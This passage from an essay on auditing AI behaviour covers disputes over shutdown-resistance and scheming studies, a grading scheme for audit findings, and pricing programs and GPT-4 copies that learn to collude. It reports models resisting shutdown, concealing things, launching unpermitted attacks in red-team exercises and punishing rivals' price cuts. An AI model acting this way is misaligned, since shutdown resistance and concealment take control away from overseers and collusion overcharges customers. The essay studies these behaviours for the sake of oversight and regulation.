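Their best suggestion is to change the story while keeping the structure of the experiment. A model told to finish a task and also to shut down has conflicting instructions, as does a model told to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. If a model wavers equally in both cases, the shutdown experiment shows how it handles conflict and provides no evidence of a special concern for survival. The result would still matter to an operator who needs to switch the model off.

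One researcher who worked on several of the criticised experiments agrees that claims about how often models misbehave need controls, but thinks a single example can be enough for other purposes. If a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, one violation refutes the claim. This is right, and it is the same asymmetry between passing and failing. A single violation is evidence that the model can break the rules, but not of why it did or how often it does.

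The same researcher rejects the criticism of mental language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals nothing about the actor's own desires. He replies that the comparison supports talking about beliefs and desires, as long as they are attributed to the character. Most users meet only one character, the default assistant, so its aims are what matter for safety. Deception is also difficult to define without mentioning beliefs, since a deceiver has to believe something different from what it says.

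The two sides are close on that last point. Summerfield and colleagues would allow such words, but want researchers to show that a model holds an accurate view of the facts while stating something else. Investigators tried to show this for Mythos 5 and found only weak evidence. An auditor also still has to establish that the character's aims persist, because the prompt can change the character. In the games that Han and colleagues ran, a one-line persona had large and sometimes reversed effects.

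Another way to answer the complaint about contrived stories is to look for scheming outside the laboratory, in situations that nobody designed to provoke bad behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7.

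The incidents leave the complaint about interpretation unresolved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count an incident as "scheming-related" if it involves misalignment or covertness alone, so a coding agent that ignores an instruction can qualify without hiding anything. Users also choose what to post and are more likely to share something alarming. The collection is good evidence that such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but researchers can't use it to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many uneventful conversations took place. Nor does it let them replay an incident with one fact changed to find out what caused it.

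### How to word a finding

These disputes would be easier to settle if auditors stated exactly which claim their evidence supports. There are at least five, and each needs evidence that the one before it doesn't:

| Grade | Form of words | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moves | "The system did this in these tests." | Full records, the version of the system, the prompts, the number of runs and how the auditor chose which to report |
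| 2. Prediction | "This rule predicts its moves in this setting." | Correct predictions of moves that the auditor didn't use to choose the rule, and a better score than simple guesses such as repeating the last move |
| 3. Exclusion | "We tested these rival rules and excluded them." | Situations in which the rivals predict different moves, with enough repetition to allow for slips |
| 4. Goal | "This goal explains how its behaviour changes across situations." | Predictions for situations in which rival goals call for different behaviour, controls for changes in wording, and a check that the system understood the situation |
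| 5. Internal cause | "This internal state helps cause the behaviour." | A change to the state that alters behaviour as predicted, when random changes of the same size don't |

The strategy labels from earlier studies of language models don't yet reach grade 2, because labels based on resemblance haven't been shown to predict unseen moves. The direct questions that Pal and colleagues asked Claude come closer to grade 3, because an answer about mutual defection can rule out Tit-for-Tat in favour of Forgiver. This holds only for a prompt that shows one previous round.

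To move from grade 3 to grade 4, and so separate the Grim player who wants points from the vengeful one, the auditor needs a test that changes what the player stands to gain. DeepMind's team ran such a test when it moved the shutdown to the end of the task. The team's finding could read: "In this exercise, finishing the task explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown better than a strong desire to survive does." The original study supports a grade 1 finding about how often 13 models resisted, and its changes of wording show that the rate depends on the instructions, but it doesn't support a finding that any of the models wanted to live.

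The edited transcripts support part of a grade 4 finding for Opus 4.7. They show that its attacks depended on an assumption about permission, but the auditors inferred its goal of completing the exercise mainly from what it did and wrote. The evidence about Mythos 5's activations doesn't reach grade 5, because researchers read the activations without changing them. The Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues does reach grade 5, because changing the network's stored route changed its moves.

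Grade 5 doesn't include grade 4, since changing an internal state can show that the state causes defection without showing what it represents. To conclude that a particular aim causes the behaviour, an audit needs both kinds of evidence about that same aim.

Results that show no problem need equally careful wording. "We found no concealment in these transcripts, using these methods" is a grade 1 finding. It doesn't establish that the model is honest, which would be a claim about every situation the model might meet. An auditor can strengthen this finding by reporting how often the same methods detect concealment in models trained to conceal things.

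Each finding also applies to one version of a system. In replays of the break-ins, Claude Opus 5 generally backed down more often than the older models had. But when the replays started from the point where the internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped, Opus 5 never backed down, while the older model did so in 5.5% of runs. An audit of only the older model would not have revealed that difference.

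## Can conduct be judged without inferring intention?

A regulator may not need to know what a system intends if it can show that the system's conduct is harmful and avoidable. Pricing algorithms are the best-developed example. Two competing sellers who keep adjusting their prices are playing a repeated game much like the prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping the price high is cooperation and undercutting the rival is defection. But customers pay higher prices when the sellers cooperate, so regulators want the sellers to defect.

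### Why courts look for an agreement

The competitive price is the one that results when each seller makes its best reply to the other's current price. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices above that level because each expects the other to punish a price cut. This alone isn't illegal under American law. Hartline, Long and Zhang explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that courts now require an express agreement. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms raise prices together without agreeing to, as "not in itself unlawful".

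Courts infer a conspiracy from matching prices only if other evidence tends to exclude independent action. One reason is that courts can't read sellers' minds, and a firm that decides alone will also take its rivals into account. Another is that courts lack a remedy. Judge Breyer asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices.

High prices also have innocent explanations. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because more people want rooms. Sellers may also set prices badly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) discusses an earlier simulation in which learning programs raised prices even more when they had no memory of past moves. Since such programs can't punish a price cut they don't remember, their high prices probably came from a failure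 to learn.

### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for punishment as well as high prices. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and improves the estimates by trial and error. Two such programs chose among 15 prices, with only the previous round's prices as input. They had no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, their profits were typically 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

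The researchers then probed the programs by forcing one to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then returned to high prices, usually within five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other program dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in over 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain as a mechanical drift back to the old price. Programs with no memory or no concern for future profit set almost competitive prices.

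This is strong evidence of a punishing strategy, and the researchers could read each program's complete strategy directly. But each program is only a table of 3,375 numbers, and nothing in the experiment shows that it intended to punish. The firms in the simulation also did not agree to anything.

It is less clear how often this would happen in a real market. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering. Hartline and colleagues cite a 2022 re-examination of the experiment, which concluded that the simulations didn't show such programs systematically learn to collude.

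### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each copy was given recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

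The researchers compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. One also included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. With the second, they averaged 1.69. When the researchers changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is better than later profit, which should make collusion less attractive, the average stayed at 1.69. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 using the first prompt, and prices averaged 1.79.

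To test whether the models' written plans affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound games and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised the model's next price by 0.039 on average, while those about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small beside a monopolist's markup of 0.92, but they go in opposite directions, which suggests that the content of the plan mattered. The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning study because it comes from correlations in ordinary play, and a model that only follows its rival's price would produce a similar pattern.

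A merchant could use such a model without wanting to overcharge. The merchant might ask it whether it would collude and be told no, as Fish and colleagues were when they asked GPT-4. But no one could tell what happens to prices from the merchant's intentions or the model's answer. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

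### Measuring lost profit

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that requires no evidence of agreement or motive. It rests on the principle that a seller isn't colluding if its prices are close to the best replies to market conditions, including its rivals' prices. The audit measures the seller's regret, which is the average profit per round that it lost by not using the best alternative pricing rule. An alternative rule replaces each price wherever the seller charged it, for example "charge 0.50 whenever you charged 0.60". In symbols:

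regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, c is the cost of a unit, xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold in round t at price p, and σ is the replacement rule.

The calculation leaves the rivals' prices in each round unchanged. A colluding seller passes up a profitable price cut because its rival would retaliate later. The calculation leaves out that retaliation, so the missed opportunity counts as regret. The audit therefore judges sellers as if their rivals wouldn't react, a standard that Judge Breyer thought a court couldn't impose.

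An example comes from the follow-up by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. Each buyer values two sellers' products at random amounts between 0 and 1, then buys the better bargain or nothing. A unit costs Seller 1 0.10 and Seller 2 0.20. The competitive prices are 0.50 and 0.55, but two Q-learning programs usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65. With Seller 2 at 0.65, this is how Seller 1 would do per 1,000 buyers:

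| Seller 1's price | Units sold | Profit if a unit costs 0.10 | Profit if a unit costs 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 439 | 175.5 | 87.8 |
| 0.55 | 389 | 174.9 | 97.2 |
| 0.60 | 339 | 169.4 | 101.6 |
| 0.65 | 289 | 158.8 | 101.1 |

At its true cost of 0.10, Seller 1 would earn 6.1 more by charging 0.50 than by charging 0.60, so its regret is about 0.006 per buyer.

Comparing a seller's earnings only with what the best single price would have earned is too lenient a test. Suppose Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and matches Seller 2's price of 0.66 for everyone else. No single price would earn it more, so it would pass that test. But it would earn more by replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60, and the audit's measure of regret detects this.

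### Estimating regret from the seller's records

The auditor can't observe what a seller would have sold at a price it didn't charge, so the method requires sellers to choose prices partly at random and record the probabilities. Suppose Seller 1 meets one buyer in each of 1,000 rounds and charges 0.60 with probability 90% and 0.50 with probability 10%. It sells 305 units in 900 rounds at 0.60 and 44 units in 100 rounds at 0.50.

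We can estimate how many units Seller 1 would have sold by charging one price in every round if we divide the units sold at that price by the probability of charging it. This gives 305/0.9 = 339 units at 0.60 and 44/0.1 = 440 units at 0.50. With a cost of 0.10 per unit, the estimated profits are 169.4 and 176.0, so switching from 0.60 to 0.50 in every round would gain 6.6. Seller 1 charged 0.60 in only 90% of rounds, so its estimated regret is 90% of that gain, which is 5.9 per 1,000 rounds, or 0.0059 per round.

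The refined audit has four steps:

1. Estimate sales at every price. If the seller never charged a price, assume that it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did charge. If it charged nothing lower, assume that every buyer would have bought.
2. For one possible unit cost, find the most profitable replacement for each price charged, and add up the gains.
3. Repeat this for every cost the regulator considers possible, and keep the lowest regret.
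4. Add a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret the regulator is willing to tolerate.

The original audit required sellers to charge every available price occasionally. The assumption in the first step removes that requirement, which helps a shop that always chooses 2.99 over 3.00. But a seller who only ever charged 0.60 would fail, because the auditor would have to assume that every buyer would have paid 0.50.

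The estimates need a great deal of data. In the example, just two fewer sales at 0.50 would have reduced the estimated regret to zero. Hartline and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that the audit is reliable when the number of rounds is at least

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄ / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, p̄ the highest price, π the lowest probability of any price the seller uses, and α the accepted chance of error. With the two prices above, r = 0.0025 and α = 5%, T is about 280 million. This guarantee covers any pattern of demand, so a calmer market could need far fewer rounds. But the error margin in the fourth step rests on the same worst-case reasoning, and a seller with too short a record will fail however well it behaves.

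The 2025 simulation had 19 prices and a million rounds, with random experiments in 1% of the rounds. By the paper's formula, the error margin at 95% confidence would be about 150, although no price was above 0.95. Hartline and colleagues left this margin out when they compared the simulated regret with a threshold. They accept that the method suits only online markets with huge numbers of transactions, and they hope to reduce the data it needs.

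### What passing and failing mean

A pass means that the seller's prices were close to the best replies available for at least one cost the regulator considers possible. A failure means that they weren't close at any such cost, or that the data were insufficient to show that they were. In terms of the grades of audit claim, both verdicts describe moves and estimate what other moves would have earned, without establishing what the seller or its software wanted.

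Judging conduct by regret avoids many of the problems with inferring goals. One seller might charge 0.60 because it fears a price war, and another because it made a secret deal with its rival. Both have the same regret, and their customers pay the same price.

Harmful pricing can still pass. If the regulator thinks a unit might cost Seller 1 as much as 0.30, the seller passes, because 0.60 would then be its most profitable price (see the last column of the table). In the simulation, the estimated regret was about 0.012 at the true cost and 0.003 at a cost of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.006 would let the seller pass. Colluding at a low cost and competing at a high one produce the same observed behaviour here, and only evidence about costs can distinguish them. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable, or requiring pricing software to log the cost it was given.

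The audit also judges one stretch of behaviour, not the program behind it. In an example from the 2025 paper, a seller tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. This is reasonable for deciding whether customers overpaid, but a pass gives little assurance that the seller will compete after the next toss.

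A seller can fail the test through an innocent mistake. If Seller 1 charged 0.40 by mistake, it would earn 161.6 per 1,000 buyers instead of 175.5. Its regret at the true cost would be more than twice that of the colluding seller, although its customers would benefit. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing algorithms are readily available, so a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use a bad one. That may justify telling a firm to replace its software, but it is a poor reason to punish it for colluding. Before acting, a regulator could at least check whether the seller's prices were too high or too low.

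Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead obtain the programs and test them in simulated markets. Hartline, Long and Zhang object that a program could behave differently under examination, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Their audit avoids this problem by using records from the real market.

### What the new laws require

California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, doesn't adopt a regret test. Its first prohibition covers using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade (Counsel Stack, *California § 16729*), so it still depends on an agreement. The second prohibits coercing someone else to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that this part requires no agreement but leaves "coerce" undefined. Legislative documents suggest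 that coercion includes penalising firms that decline a recommended price.

An earlier draft relied more on states of mind. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have covered people who intended an algorithm to set or recommend prices, and users who knew or should have known that others would use the same algorithm for similar products.

| Rule | What it turns on |
|---|---|
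| AB 325, first prohibition | Use or distribution as part of an agreement |
| AB 325, second prohibition | Coercion, with no agreement needed |
| Earlier draft of AB 325 | Intent, or what the user knew or should have known |
| San Francisco's 2024 ban on rent-setting algorithms | Use of the software |

(The description of San Francisco's ban follows Hartline and colleagues, who object that such a ban also excludes algorithms that would increase competition.)

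AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's main antitrust law. A complaint now needs facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but doesn't have to rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) calls it an open question whether this lower standard will apply in federal court. In either court, matching prices may help a plaintiff start a case without being enough to win it.

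The law may not cover the collusion in the experiments. Legislative staff concluded that it does not affect businesses that use their own pricing software, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). On that reading, the law would not cover two firms whose separate programs learned to punish price cuts. If two merchants independently used the same language model, a court might have to decide whether they shared an algorithm, but the first prohibition would still require an agreement between them.

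Purpose can matter even when prices are identical. Hartline and colleagues compare a seller that deliberately gives its software a false, higher cost with one that enters the true cost and whose software reaches the same high price on its own. They count only the second case as algorithmic collusion. A regulator who wants to bring prices down could order both sellers to change their software. A court deciding whether either seller deceived anyone or joined a conspiracy would need evidence of what the people involved knew and agreed to, which the prices don't show.
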